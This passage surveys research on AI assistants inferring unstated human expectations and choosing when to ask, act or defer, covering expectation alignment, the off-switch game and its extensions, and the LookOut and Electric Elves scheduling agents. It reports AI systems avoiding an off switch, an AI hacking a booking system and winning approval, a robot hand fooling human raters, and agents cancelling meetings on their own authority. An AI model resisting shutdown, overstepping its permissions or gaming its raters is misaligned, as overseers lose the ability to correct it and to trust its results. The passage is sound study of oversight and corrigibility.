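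The robot therefore asks whether using the ladder is part of the goal. If the answer is no, it finds its own way to make tea with the good leaves. It also puts the ladder next to the cupboard, because the user expected it there and nobody has told the robot that the ladder's position doesn't matter.

By this reasoning, one question should be enough, but the program asked an average of 4.2 over ten runs, and once asked eight. Mechergui and Sreedharan don't explain why. Ties are a possible reason. If the program gives the ladder a probability of 1, the formula gives every other question a value of 1 too. With eight facts in random order, the program would need an average of 4.5 questions to reach the ladder.

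### Most of the savings came from not asking at all

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on 25 standard planning problems, ten times each. They hid one fact from each goal and made the simulated person's model too optimistic by deleting some preconditions and side effects of actions. A program answered every question correctly.

| Domain | Facts the robot could ask about | Problems solved without questions | Average questions in the others |
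|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 3–8 | 0 of 5 | 2.6–7.3 |
| Driving trucks | 21–26 | 4 of 5 | 14.1 |
| Elevators | 24–25 | 3 of 5 | 6.7 and 14.0 |
| Logistics | 12–13 | 2 of 5 | 9.8–10.8 |
| Planetary rover | 42–69 | 4 of 5 | 29.3 |

In 13 of the 25 problems, the robot could achieve everything the person expected and asked no questions. In most of the others, it asked about more than half of the possible facts, and in the block problems it asked about nearly all of them. The researchers compared the method only with asking about everything, so we can't tell whether its ranking is better than a random order. The whole process took 0.7 to 35 seconds, but few people would patiently answer 29 questions about a rover's goal.

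### Expectations as limits on where the robot goes

*Expectation Alignment* extends the idea to tasks where actions have uncertain results and the person specifies a reward function. The robot needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. The model is a Markov decision process, like the one for lamp repair except that the robot always knows the current state.

The paper's first example has two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor who has confused the switches rewards the robot for pressing the wrong one. Mechergui and Sreedharan use this example to prove that sometimes no reward function can both seem right to the person and work in reality. The proof depends on rewarding the robot for pressing a switch. If the supervisor could reward it for reaching the safe state instead, that reward would work whichever switch led there.

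The person's expectation about where the robot should and shouldn't go stays the same in both models. The researchers express it using x(s), the occupancy frequency of state s, which measures how often a policy visits s and gives less weight to later visits. An expectation consists of a set of states, a comparison such as = or >, and a number k. "Never enter s" becomes x(s) = 0, and "visit s" becomes x(s) > 0. A reward function is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal in the robot's model breaks an expectation.

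The robot knows the reward function and the person's model, but not the expectations. It assumes that the person checked the reward function against every policy that is optimal in their own model. This gives it two lists of candidates:

- **Possibly forbidden:** states that none of these policies visits. If one of them did visit a forbidden state, the person would have chosen a different reward.
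- **Possibly required:** states that all of these policies visit.

The robot can compile both lists by linear programming, a standard method for optimizing a quantity under linear constraints. The main constraint is that visits have to add up:

x(s) = (1 if s is the starting state, otherwise 0) + γ × (arrivals from all states)

Here γ is the discount for later visits. For each state, one linear program looks for an optimal policy that visits it, and another looks for an optimal policy that avoids it.

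The robot then uses its own model to look for a policy that avoids every possibly forbidden state and visits every possibly required one. For each condition, a variable d measures how far the policy falls short, and the program minimizes the sum of these variables. The paper prints the condition for required states as x + d ≥ 0, which every policy satisfies, so a working program needs a small positive number in place of the zero. If the sum is zero, the robot follows the policy without asking anything.

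If some d is positive, the robot asks the human about that state, for example "Do I need to avoid this square?" If the human says yes, the robot treats the condition as a fixed rule, and if the human says no, it drops the condition. The robot then tries again until it finds a policy, discovers that none exists, or runs out of states to ask about.

### The comparison with inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) introduced a method that treats a written reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted in the environment they had in mind, rather than as a full statement of the designer's goal. A robot whose designer thought only about grass and dirt would be unsure how bad lava is and would go around it if planning cautiously.

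This method allows for a designer who didn't foresee lava, but it assumes that the reward works reasonably well in the environment they did consider. Mechergui and Sreedharan also allow for a designer who misunderstood that environment.

They compared their algorithm with a simplified version of inverse reward design in five kinds of grid world. These are the averages for the largest grid of each kind:

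| World | What the person gets wrong | Grid | Questions asked | Time | Expectations broken by inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | Doesn't know about a movable walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 139 s | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | Where the obstacles are | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 135 s | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | Which doors the robot can use | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 225 s | 1.0 |
| Puddle | Where the different terrain is | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 133 s | 1.3 |
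| Maze | Which paths are open | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 s | 1.4 |

The new algorithm can't choose a policy that breaks an expectation, provided the person's model is right and their answers are true. Inverse reward design took less than a second but usually chose a policy that broke at least one expectation. It was at a disadvantage, though, because unlike the new algorithm it couldn't ask questions. The researchers also left out the step that calculates how uncertain it should be, which is the basis of its caution, and instead assigned a high reward to every possibly required state and a penalty to every possibly forbidden one. A third method, which asks about side effects, failed to solve any problem within 30 minutes.

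### When the robot doesn't know the person's model

Both of Mechergui and Sreedharan's methods take the user's model as given. Suppose the robot wrongly thinks the user believes that the leaves on the top shelf are poor. When it simulates the user's plan, the final state doesn't include good leaves. The robot still asks about the ladder but never about the leaves, so it may make bad tea even though its algorithm guarantees success.

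The robot could also be wrong about how well the person plans. *Expectation Alignment* includes an extension for people who sometimes choose suboptimal policies. A state then counts as possibly forbidden if at least one plausible policy avoids it, and as possibly required if at least one visits it. This makes both lists longer and would probably lead to more questions, but the researchers didn't test it.

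*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou et al., 2025) replaces the single known model with a set of possible ones. In its example, a tourist who doesn't know about the metro asks for a route to an art museum, expecting to cross the river and pass through the city centre. The version published in 2026 adds that the tourist wanted to see the centre, and that the robot prefers the metro because some roads are under construction.

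A bottleneck is a state that every route to the goal must pass through. The tourist thinks the city centre is a bottleneck, so they see no need to mention it. The robot collects the bottlenecks from all the models the tourist might have and tries to visit every one. If it can't, it first asks the tourist about those it can't reach at all. If the tourist says yes to any of these, no route will satisfy them, so the robot can stop.

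In simulations on 4 × 4 grids, this took 2.0 to 3.3 questions on average, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 for asking about every bottleneck. On 8 × 8 grids, it took about 3.2 questions instead of 11.6 in three of the four environments, and made no difference in the fourth. But narrowing down the candidates took more than five minutes on the larger grids.

Even a perfect model of someone's beliefs may not reveal what they want. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) examines when a person's feedback and a model of their beliefs are enough to infer their true objective. It calls the belief model complete if any two objectives that would produce the same feedback also assign the same value to everything the AI might do. In the tea example, the belief model is incomplete because someone who believes all the leaves in the house are good will ask for "tea" whether or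 not they care about quality. The robot can therefore learn their preference only by asking.

### Expecting something is different from wanting it

The methods also assume that everything the person wants is part of what they expect. But people's expectations partly reflect what they think is possible. If the person believes there are only cheap leaves in the house, the expected state contains tea made from cheap leaves. A robot that can make that tea will do so without mentioning the better leaves it has found.

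*Expectation Alignment* has a similar problem. When the robot searches for a policy that meets the candidate expectations, the reward no longer affects its choice. In the walkway world, it could take a slow route that breaks no expectation and never ask whether the person would welcome a faster one, because it asks questions only to prevent unwanted surprises.

Tulli and colleagues use a narrower version of the assumption, in which a person's unstated wishes include only things they consider unavoidable. This excludes much of what people merely expect, but it also misses some of what they want. For example, the tourist may hope to pass a famous café that is on most routes but not all. The café isn't a bottleneck, so the robot won't ask about it.

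A designer can also try to prevent the mismatch. Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2026), in *Reducing Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, measure how much a robot's outcome differs from the one the person expected, and look for the smallest set of changes to the environment that reduces the difference. In an example from the 2024 version by Sikes and colleagues, someone asks a robot to water plants under heat lamps and expects it to use a watering pail. The robot uses a hose, splashes the lamps and starts a fire. The designer could have removed the hose or covered the lamps.

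The measure counts the facts that are true in only one of the two final states. If the designer doesn't know which plan the person has in mind, the method calculates the largest and smallest possible differences over all plans. The designer then doesn't have to ask the person anything, but still needs a model of their beliefs. The largest difference may also come from a plan nobody would expect, which could lead the designer to make unnecessary changes.

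### Language models given the same problem

In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested whether language models could do this reasoning without a special algorithm. They created 500 planning problems in five domains. For each problem, they gave the model the robot's task, the person's mistaken version of it, the person's plan and part of the goal, and asked it to name the whole goal.

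When told to name the goal directly, none of the models asked a question first. The best result came from Qwen3.5-27B, which named exactly the right goal in 52% of the planetary rover problems it completed, but only 12% in a satellite domain.

The researchers then told the models to ask questions. Another language model, which knew the true goal, played the person. With the same wording of the main request, Gemma-4-26B improved from 13% to 42% on stacking blocks but hardly changed in the other domains. Qwen improved from 19% to 27% on blocks but did worse in the other four domains, falling to 37% on the rover problems.

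After the models asked questions, the share of answers that included goals the person didn't have rose from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen. The simulated person sometimes gave false information, which partly explains the increase. But it also often listed the goals outright, so the models sometimes failed even when they had been told much of the answer. Both are fairly small models with downloadable weights, and Sikes and Sreedharan plan to test paid models, which may do better.

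## The off-switch game: when deferring to the human pays

When Mechergui and Sreedharan's robots asked questions, a program answered in place of a person and never made a mistake. Real people sometimes approve a bad plan or reject a good one. Whether a robot should still let them decide depends on how often they are wrong and how unsure the robot is.

The off-switch game is a small mathematical model of this choice. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues designed it in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) to study whether an AI would let people switch it off. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to prevent that because, as coauthor Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The model also applies whenever a robot could ask before acting, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses the broader name "AI assistance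 game".

### Act, switch off or wait

A robot is considering a single action that is worth U to the human. U is positive if the action would leave the human better off and negative if worse off. The human knows U, while the robot only has probabilities for its possible values. The robot moves first, and its sole aim is to get the human as much value as possible.

| Robot's choice | Result if the human would allow the action | Result if the human would switch the robot off |
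|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Wait for the human to decide | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Acting at once yields E[U], the average of U over the robot's probabilities, and switching off yields 0. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the result is whichever is larger, U or 0. That is at least as good as U and at least as good as 0 in every case, so it is also at least as good on average:

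E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is therefore never worse than the alternatives. If G is the average gain from the good cases and L the average loss from the bad ones, each weighted by its probability, then acting yields G − L, switching off yields 0, and waiting yields G. Waiting beats acting by L and switching off by G, so its advantage over the better of the two is the smaller of G and L. This advantage is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is almost sure that the action is good.

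The argument works only because the human's decision depends on U. If lightning struck the off switch at random, waiting would amount to choosing randomly between acting and switching off, which can't have a higher expected value than the better of the two.

### How many mistakes the human can make

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. Then G is 6 and L is 3.2. On average, acting yields 2.8 and deferring to a perfect judge yields 6.

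Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad. A good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e:

value of deferring = 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 8 = 6 − 9.2e

Deferring loses its advantage when its payoff falls to 2.8, which happens when the human's error rate is about 35%. If the human decides by tossing a coin, deferring yields 1.4, halfway between the payoffs of acting and switching off.

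Asking also takes up the human's time. If this lowers the payoff by c, deferring yields 6 − 9.2e − c, so the human has to be more accurate for deferring to be worthwhile.

| Cost of asking | Highest error rate at which asking still pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 34.8% |
| 1 | 23.9% |
| 2 | 13.0% |
| 3 | 2.2% |

If asking lowers utility by more than 3.2, the robot shouldn't ask even a perfect judge. The scheduling assistants in the next section had to account for this kind of loss.

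When asking carries no penalty, the break-even error rate is the smaller of G and L, divided by G + L. A more confident robot therefore tolerates fewer mistakes. The limit is 35% when the robot thinks the action is good with probability 0.6, about 8% at 0.9, and below 1% at 0.99. The formula uses the robot's own probabilities, so an overconfident robot will stop asking just as readily as one whose confidence is justified.

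Whether the robot should defer also depends on which kind of mistake the person makes. If they approve every good action but also some bad ones, deferring is never worse than acting, because at worst they approve everything and the robot has asked a needless question. If they stop every bad action but also refuse some good ones, deferring becomes worse than acting once they refuse more than 53% of the good ones. The section on coding agents reports how often people make each kind of mistake.

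Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car can be fairly sure that it should drive there safely and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

For less extreme cases, they assume a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake, and a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of waiting is then

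Δ = σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × (probability of an override)

The slope measures how much more likely the human is to approve as the action's value rises. An override is a decision against the robot's best guess. The second term is the value that would be lost to overrides if they were random. The first term is the value gained because they are not random, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any belief and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot facing an imperfect human will keep its off switch only if the robot is uncertain.

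When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated robots with different amounts of uncertainty, the human got the most value from one whose uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty than that made the robot more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

The game also makes the human the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with another source might disable its switch, learn about U from that source, and then decide what to do.

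### Obeying someone who gives imperfect orders

In the off-switch game, the human makes one decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a human who gives a series of orders, some of them mistaken. It compares a robot that always obeys with one that uses the orders to estimate what the human values, then chooses whether to follow the latest one.

If the first robot's model of the human is right, it does at least as well on average as the obedient one. The best possible robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise, the accumulated evidence about the human's values eventually outweighs any single order, and the robot follows only the orders that serve those values. The robot has more to gain when the human makes many mistakes, but those mistakes also slow its learning.

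These results, which seem to favor not deferring, change when the robot's model of the human's values is wrong. The robot represents those values as weights on features of the options, such as price and distance. In simulations, a robot whose model lacked some of the relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with irrelevant extra features was more obedient than it needed to be, but still ended up with the full advantage over one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

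Suppose a robot compares three restaurants only by price and distance, and is missing a feature for allergy safety. The first restaurant is cheap and close, the third is expensive and far away, and the second is exactly halfway between them on both. If a person's preferences are a weighted sum of price and distance, either the first or the third restaurant will always be at least as good as the second. But someone with a nut allergy may order the robot to book the second because it has the only safe kitchen. The robot will treat this order as a mistake, however often the person repeats it.

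Milli and colleagues turned this sort of disagreement into a test of the robot's model. Their robot estimates values by choosing the weights that make the human's orders most probable. If it estimates them from a single order, it should nearly always agree with that order, because some set of weights will usually make the order the best choice. So the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it would have agreed with each one, based on that order alone. If it would often have disagreed, its model probably lacks a feature, and it keeps obeying. In simulations, this check improved the results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when they weren't.

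This robot treats repeated mismatches as a reason to stop relying on its model of the human, whereas the repair assistant used a mismatch to reject a single suggestion.

### A sign error that defeats the off switch

A check for missing features won't necessarily catch other errors. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined a robot that is properly uncertain about one thing and wrong about another. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot learns what a human values while helping them.)

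The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which value applies. There is also a 10% chance that the robot's software has a sign error that makes it calculate +54 instead of −50.

A robot with this error prefers the risky action in either case, since both 2 and 54 are more than 1. It can learn from the human's orders which case applies, but that doesn't help because the mistake is in how it values the outcome. The error and the dangerous case coincide 5% of the time, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Even if everything else goes perfectly, the average result is −1.05.

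Adding an off switch that the robot can ignore changes nothing. If the designers force the robot to obey a shutdown command, the human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that takes the risky path. The payoff is then 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

This solution fails if the robot can avoid the place where the switch works, because the faulty robot expects to gain by avoiding it. Carey tried changing the robot's rewards to prevent this. A large reward for shutting down made even a working robot shut down when it should have been doing something useful. A shutdown reward equal to what the robot expected to get by continuing worked when avoiding the switch carried a small penalty, but failed when it carried a small bonus.

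The off-switch theorem doesn't rule out these failures because it assumes that the robot's probabilities are right. People want an off switch mainly for cases where such assumptions have failed, so Carey argues for systems whose shutdown depends on fewer things working, such as only one small module that engineers have verified. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points to a more basic assumption, that the AI is already trying to serve the human's interests, and calls building such an AI a difficult open problem.

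### When each side knows something different

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and find that a robot should sometimes act without asking, even if the human is perfectly rational and the robot wants exactly what the human wants.

In their example, an assistant has a program that will delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the program was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

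| | Program for version 1.0 | Program for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs 1.0** | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| **Computer runs 2.0** | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks, "Shall I run it?" The human doesn't know which program the assistant has. On version 2.0, saying yes yields +2 on average, so the human approves. On version 1.0, saying yes yields −1 on average, so the human refuses. The overall average is 1.

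The assistant does better by asking only about the 2.0 program and running the 1.0 program without asking, since the worst result from the 1.0 program is −1. The human still approves on version 2.0 and refuses on version 1.0. The average is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4, or 1.75.

But the assistant could include what it knows in the question. If it says, "This program is for version 2.0. Shall I run it?", the human can approve only the two matching combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can make every decision without any loss. So whether a question is worth asking can depend on what the assistant includes in it.

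Telling the human only part of what the assistant knows has less predictable effects. Letting the assistant send more messages never lowers the best achievable result, but it can make the assistant ask less often. The assistant can also ask less often when the human knows more. In a second example, the computer runs one of three versions and the program is of type A or type B.

| | Type A | Type B |
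|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | +3 |
| **Version 2.0** | +3 | +3 |

If the human knows only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask, and the average is 1. If the human knows the whole number, the assistant should run type A without asking and ask only about type B. The human then knows from being asked that the program is type B, so they can approve it on every version except 1.0. This raises the average to 1.33. If the assistant asked about both types, the human couldn't tell them apart, and the average would be 1.17.

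How often a system asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses the human's knowledge. In both examples, though, the best strategy includes actions that turn out badly and that the human would have stopped if the assistant had explained them. Garber and colleagues also assume that asking carries no penalty and that the human and the assistant each know how the other behaves. Real users may not notice that the assistant asks only about certain programs. Garber and colleagues show that even when the human never notices this pattern, giving the human more information can lead the assistant to ask less.

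### A doctor whose wrong choices are informative

In the examples so far, the human's knowledge helps because the human uses it well. *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) shows that an AI can benefit from knowing what a human intends to do even if the human decides less accurately than the AI.

In their example, a doctor sees a patient regularly and decides at each visit whether to give a drug. The doctor and the AI can both see the patient's level of corticosteroid, a hormone. Only the doctor can see the patient's mood and financial situation, which the hospital keeps from the AI for privacy reasons. The AI does know how all these things affect the patient's health.

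These are the figures for a patient with a low corticosteroid level. The four situations are equally likely.

| Mood | Finances | Chance of being healthy without the drug | Chance with the drug | Doctor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Wealthy | 20% | 90% | No drug |
| Positive | Poor | 90% | 20% | Drug |
| Negative | Wealthy | 80% | 30% | Drug |
| Negative | Poor | 30% | 80% | No drug |

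The doctor chooses the worse treatment every time, so only 25% of these patients are healthy. The AI on its own can't do better than 55%, the average for either treatment. But the doctor rejects the drug in exactly the situations where it works, the first and the last. If the AI asks what the doctor intends and then does the opposite, 85% of the patients are healthy.

The doctor's choice is good evidence about facts the AI can't see, even though it is bad advice. To use that evidence, the AI has to consult the doctor without deferring to the doctor's choice. The same is true of the earlier example with values of +10 and −8. Deferring to a judge who is wrong 90% of the time is worth −2.28, but a robot that could do the opposite of what this judge says would get 5.08. The off-switch game doesn't allow this because the human's decision is final.

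Zhang and Bareinboim prove that an AI that makes the best use of the human's intended action never does worse than one that doesn't know it, because the AI can always ignore the information. Knowing the intended action doesn't help if the human's choice depends only on things the AI can already see. In a simulation covering many visits, the doctor earned a total reward of 4,649, the AI alone earned 12,162 (about the same as choosing at random), and the AI that knew the doctor's intentions earned 19,650.

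Zhang and Bareinboim chose the numbers to make the doctor wrong every time, which no real doctor would be. In practice, the AI has to know how the doctor's choices relate to the results. It can learn this by trying both treatments after each kind of intended choice, which took about 25 episodes in the simulation, or two when the AI also had 5,000 records of past decisions. With real patients, this would mean sometimes giving a treatment just to see what happens. The model also assumes the doctor's habits stay the same. A doctor who noticed the AI doing the opposite might start choosing differently, and the AI would misread the new choices.

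### Spending a limited budget of advice

A doctor can't give an opinion on every decision, so Zhang and Bareinboim also designed a hybrid agent that can ask on only a certain share of visits. At each visit, the agent uses what it can see to decide whether to ask for the doctor's intention, and then chooses a treatment.

To find the best strategy, the researchers calculate how often the agent should be in each situation and what it should do there, much as *Expectation Alignment* did with occupancy frequencies. They limit the share of time the agent spends asking, and they require that the treatment not depend on the doctor's intention unless the agent has asked. This requirement turns the calculation from a linear program into a polynomial one, which is harder to solve.

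| Largest share of time with advice | Total reward |
|---|---|
| None | 12,162 |
| 10% | 13,023 |
| 50% | 15,580 |
| 90% | 18,736 |
| Always | 19,650 |

The benefit is roughly proportional to the budget: half the advice brings a little under half of the gain. This makes sense because advice raises the patient's chance of being healthy by 30 percentage points at both corticosteroid levels, so there are no visits where asking helps much more. In a task where most decisions were obvious and a few were difficult, a small budget could bring most of the benefit.

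### What the human thought they were approving

An approval is useful evidence only if the robot knows what the human thought they were approving. Anca Dragan, who helped to develop the off-switch game, gave an example in a 2024 talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*. You ask an AI to book a table at a restaurant that is full. It hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's name with yours. You see the reservation and give the AI a thumbs up, which you wouldn't have done had you known about the hacking.

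Dragan recommends that AI systems stay uncertain about what people want, so that they don't draw firm conclusions from accidental patterns in the feedback. But she warns that this doesn't help if the feedback is systematically biased.

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré propose treating a person's feedback as a rating of what they believed the AI had done. They describe an earlier experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to be holding it, and people rated this as a success. Given what they believed, a system could infer that they valued grasping the ball, and learn to do that instead of placing the hand in front of it.

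The researchers assume that a person rates something by adding up the value of each feature they think it has. For example, suppose a reviewer scores two programs that both work and both contain a security flaw.

| Program | What it contains | What the reviewer notices | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Working code, security flaw | Working code | +1 |
| Second | Working code, security flaw | Working code, security flaw | −4 |

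If the system assumes that the reviewer saw everything, the scores contradict each other. Given what the reviewer noticed, the system can infer that working code is worth 1 and a security flaw is worth −5, so the first program should also have scored −4.

This wouldn't work if the reviewer had seen only the first program. The scores would contain no information about security flaws, and the system might even infer that the reviewer likes them. The reviewer has to notice each kind of flaw at least some of the time, but can miss individual cases.

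The method also needs an accurate estimate of what the reviewer noticed. This estimate is another mental model, but the system uses it to interpret the reviewer's answer after they have seen the result.

Lang and Forré suggest using a large AI model's internal representations to describe what a program really contains, and a modified version of the same model to describe what the reviewer believes. The modified version could be a copy instructed to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier, less capable version from the same training run. They haven't tested either, and they call this the most speculative part of their proposal. A model that imitates a human reviewer in its answers may still represent the security flaw internally, in which case the system would wrongly treat the flaw as one the reviewer had seen and approved.

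## Scheduling assistants that had to act, ask or wait

In the off-switch game, a question is worth asking only if the human's answer improves the result enough to outweigh the disruption of asking. Two early office assistants had to estimate both the improvement and the disruption for real people. LookOut decided whether an email called for a calendar entry, and Electric Elves decided what to do when someone was running late for a meeting.

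### LookOut's three options

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft Research prototype that worked with the Outlook email program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to check their calendar or make an appointment. It could then open the calendar and fill in a draft appointment, ask the user whether to do so, or do nothing.

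The estimate came from a text classifier trained on about 500 messages that were relevant to the calendar and 500 that weren't. LookOut also learned from its own user by storing a message as another relevant example if the user opened the calendar within a set time of reading it.

LookOut chose the option with the highest expected utility. Each outcome has a value that depends on what the assistant does and whether the user wants the appointment. If p is the probability that the user wants it, then

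expected utility = p × (value if wanted) + (1 − p) × (value if not wanted)

Suppose the values are as follows:

| Option | User wants the appointment | User doesn't want it | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 | p |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.2p |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 | 1 − 0.8p |

The assistant should do nothing when p is below 0.4, ask when it is between 0.4 and 0.75, and act when it is above 0.75. At 0.5, for example, acting is worth 0.5, doing nothing 0.6 and asking 0.7. If questions did not burden the user at all, asking would be worth 1 in both columns and could never be worse than acting or doing nothing, as in the off-switch game.

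LookOut's users could enter their own values or just set the two thresholds. Choosing a threshold implies a judgement about how bad one mistake is compared with another. In this example, acting on an unwanted appointment is 0.6 worse than asking about it, while asking about a wanted one is 0.2 worse than acting. That three-to-one ratio puts the upper threshold at 0.75. A user who raised it to 0.95 would be treating an unwanted action as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary question.

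The thresholds help only if the probabilities are accurate. If users wanted an appointment for only half of the messages that LookOut scored at 0.8, it would open the calendar when it should have asked. Some language-model planners address this problem with a statistical guarantee, which the next section explains.

### How a busy user changes the thresholds

Suppose the user is busy, and a question lowers the value of asking by a further 0.1, to 0.7 if they want the appointment and 0.5 if they don't. Asking is then best when p is between 0.5 and 0.625, rather than between 0.4 and 0.75. If the reduction is more than about 0.16, the assistant should never ask. It should act when p is above 0.56 and otherwise do nothing.

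Horvitz also discusses how a calendar that opens uninvited is more annoying when someone is concentrating on another task. If this lowers the value of an unwanted action from 0 to −0.2 and questions are no more disruptive than before, the upper threshold rises to 0.8 and the assistant should ask more often. If concentration also makes questions more disruptive, asking is best between 0.5 and 0.7, which is still narrower than the original range.

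Someone in a hurry may also lose more when the assistant fails to help. If doing nothing about a wanted appointment is worth 0 instead of 0.2, the lower threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.33. So a designer can't just make the assistant ask fewer questions whenever the user seems busy, because the right change depends on which outcomes have become worse for the user.

Horvitz also found that how disruptive an interruption is depends on its timing. Data from several users showed that people took longer to be ready for scheduling help when a message was longer, though the delay eventually levelled off. LookOut used this pattern to time its offer. In one version, an animated character asked the question aloud. If the user didn't answer, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer for an answer when LookOut calculated that the user probably wanted help, or when it detected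 the user saying "hmmm".

Microsoft's page on *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* mentions a 1998 television commercial in which Horvitz demonstrated LookOut. But the paper gives no figures on how often LookOut guessed correctly or whether it saved people time, so it is better evidence for the reasoning behind the system than for how well the system worked.

### Agents that cancelled the wrong meetings

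LookOut could safely drop an unanswered question because the user could still open the calendar by hand. An unanswered question is more serious when other people are waiting for the decision. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe ran into this problem with Electric Elves, a system they and their colleagues built for their research group at the University of Southern California (*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, 2002).

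Each member of the group had a software agent called Friday, which tracked its user's location from sources such as their calendar, computer activity and a GPS device. If the user seemed likely to miss the start of a meeting, Friday could ask them what to do, postpone or cancel the meeting, or tell the others whether its user was coming. It also ordered lunches and volunteered its user to give research presentations.

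The first version of Friday learned from examples. For each decision, it recorded about a dozen facts about the situation and asked the user what they wanted and whether it should make such decisions by itself in future. It used the answers to learn two decision trees, which are sets of branching yes-or-no rules, one for deciding what to do and one for deciding whether to ask.

Early tests went well, but when the second tree told Friday to ask, it waited for an answer indefinitely. Colleagues sat in the meeting room while Friday waited for a user who wasn't going to reply. The researchers added a time limit, so that Friday would make the decision itself after five minutes. Scerri and colleagues list four failures that followed:

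- Milind Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too broadly from its examples.
- David Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One Friday postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give. It had again learned too broad a rule, and applied it when he didn't answer in time.

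The repeated postponement is the most instructive failure, because Friday was correctly applying a rule it had learned. Each five-minute delay was reasonable for its user, but the rule didn't account for the other attendees or the earlier delays. The other failures show that a time limit doesn't make an agent more competent. Friday asked the user when it had learned that the user should decide, then made that decision itself five minutes later with no new information.

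Friday might eventually have learned better rules from more examples, but the researchers thought this would take a very large amount of data, so they represented the costs explicitly instead.

### Planning for a person who doesn't answer

The new version planned ahead for the chance that the user might not reply. A transfer-of-control strategy is a sequence of steps that pass a decision between the agent and the person, and may also allow more time to make it. For example, Friday might ask the user, postpone the meeting if there is no reply, keep waiting, and finally decide for itself.

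The value of such a strategy is

EU = ∫ P(t) × [Q(t) − W(t)] dt

The integral adds up the results for every time t at which the decision might be made. P(t) is the probability density of a decision at that time, which depends on how quickly the person tends to reply. Q(t) is the expected quality of a decision by whoever is in control, and W(t) is the penalty for having made everyone wait until then. Postponing the meeting adds a fixed penalty but returns the waiting penalty to the lower value it had at an earlier time.

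Scerri and colleagues estimated that users took an average of five minutes to answer a question on their office computer and an hour on a handheld Palm device. In an invented example, Friday asks the user five minutes before a meeting. The user's decision is worth 10 points and Friday's is worth 4. Waiting has no penalty until the meeting starts, and then the penalty is 2 points per minute. Postponing the meeting by 15 minutes has a penalty of 2 points. The example assumes that the user is equally likely to reply in any minute.

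| Strategy | User at their desk | User with a handheld device |
|---|---|---|
| Friday decides at once | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Ask, and wait as long as it takes | 6.3 | −100 |
| Ask, then decide when the meeting is due to start | 7.8 | 4.5 |
| Ask, postpone once if there is no reply, then decide at the new time | 9.2 | 3.9 |

Postponing is worthwhile when the user is at their desk, because they will probably reply within the extra 15 minutes. When they are using the handheld device, they probably won't, so the delay inconveniences the group with little benefit. Delays also help little when someone replies almost immediately. Scerri and colleagues found that delaying is most valuable between these extremes.

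The advantage of asking someone on a handheld device is only about 0.5 in this example. If the message bothers the user by more than that, Friday should decide alone. The real system also included a penalty for bothering the user, which was larger for a phone message than for a question on the user's screen.

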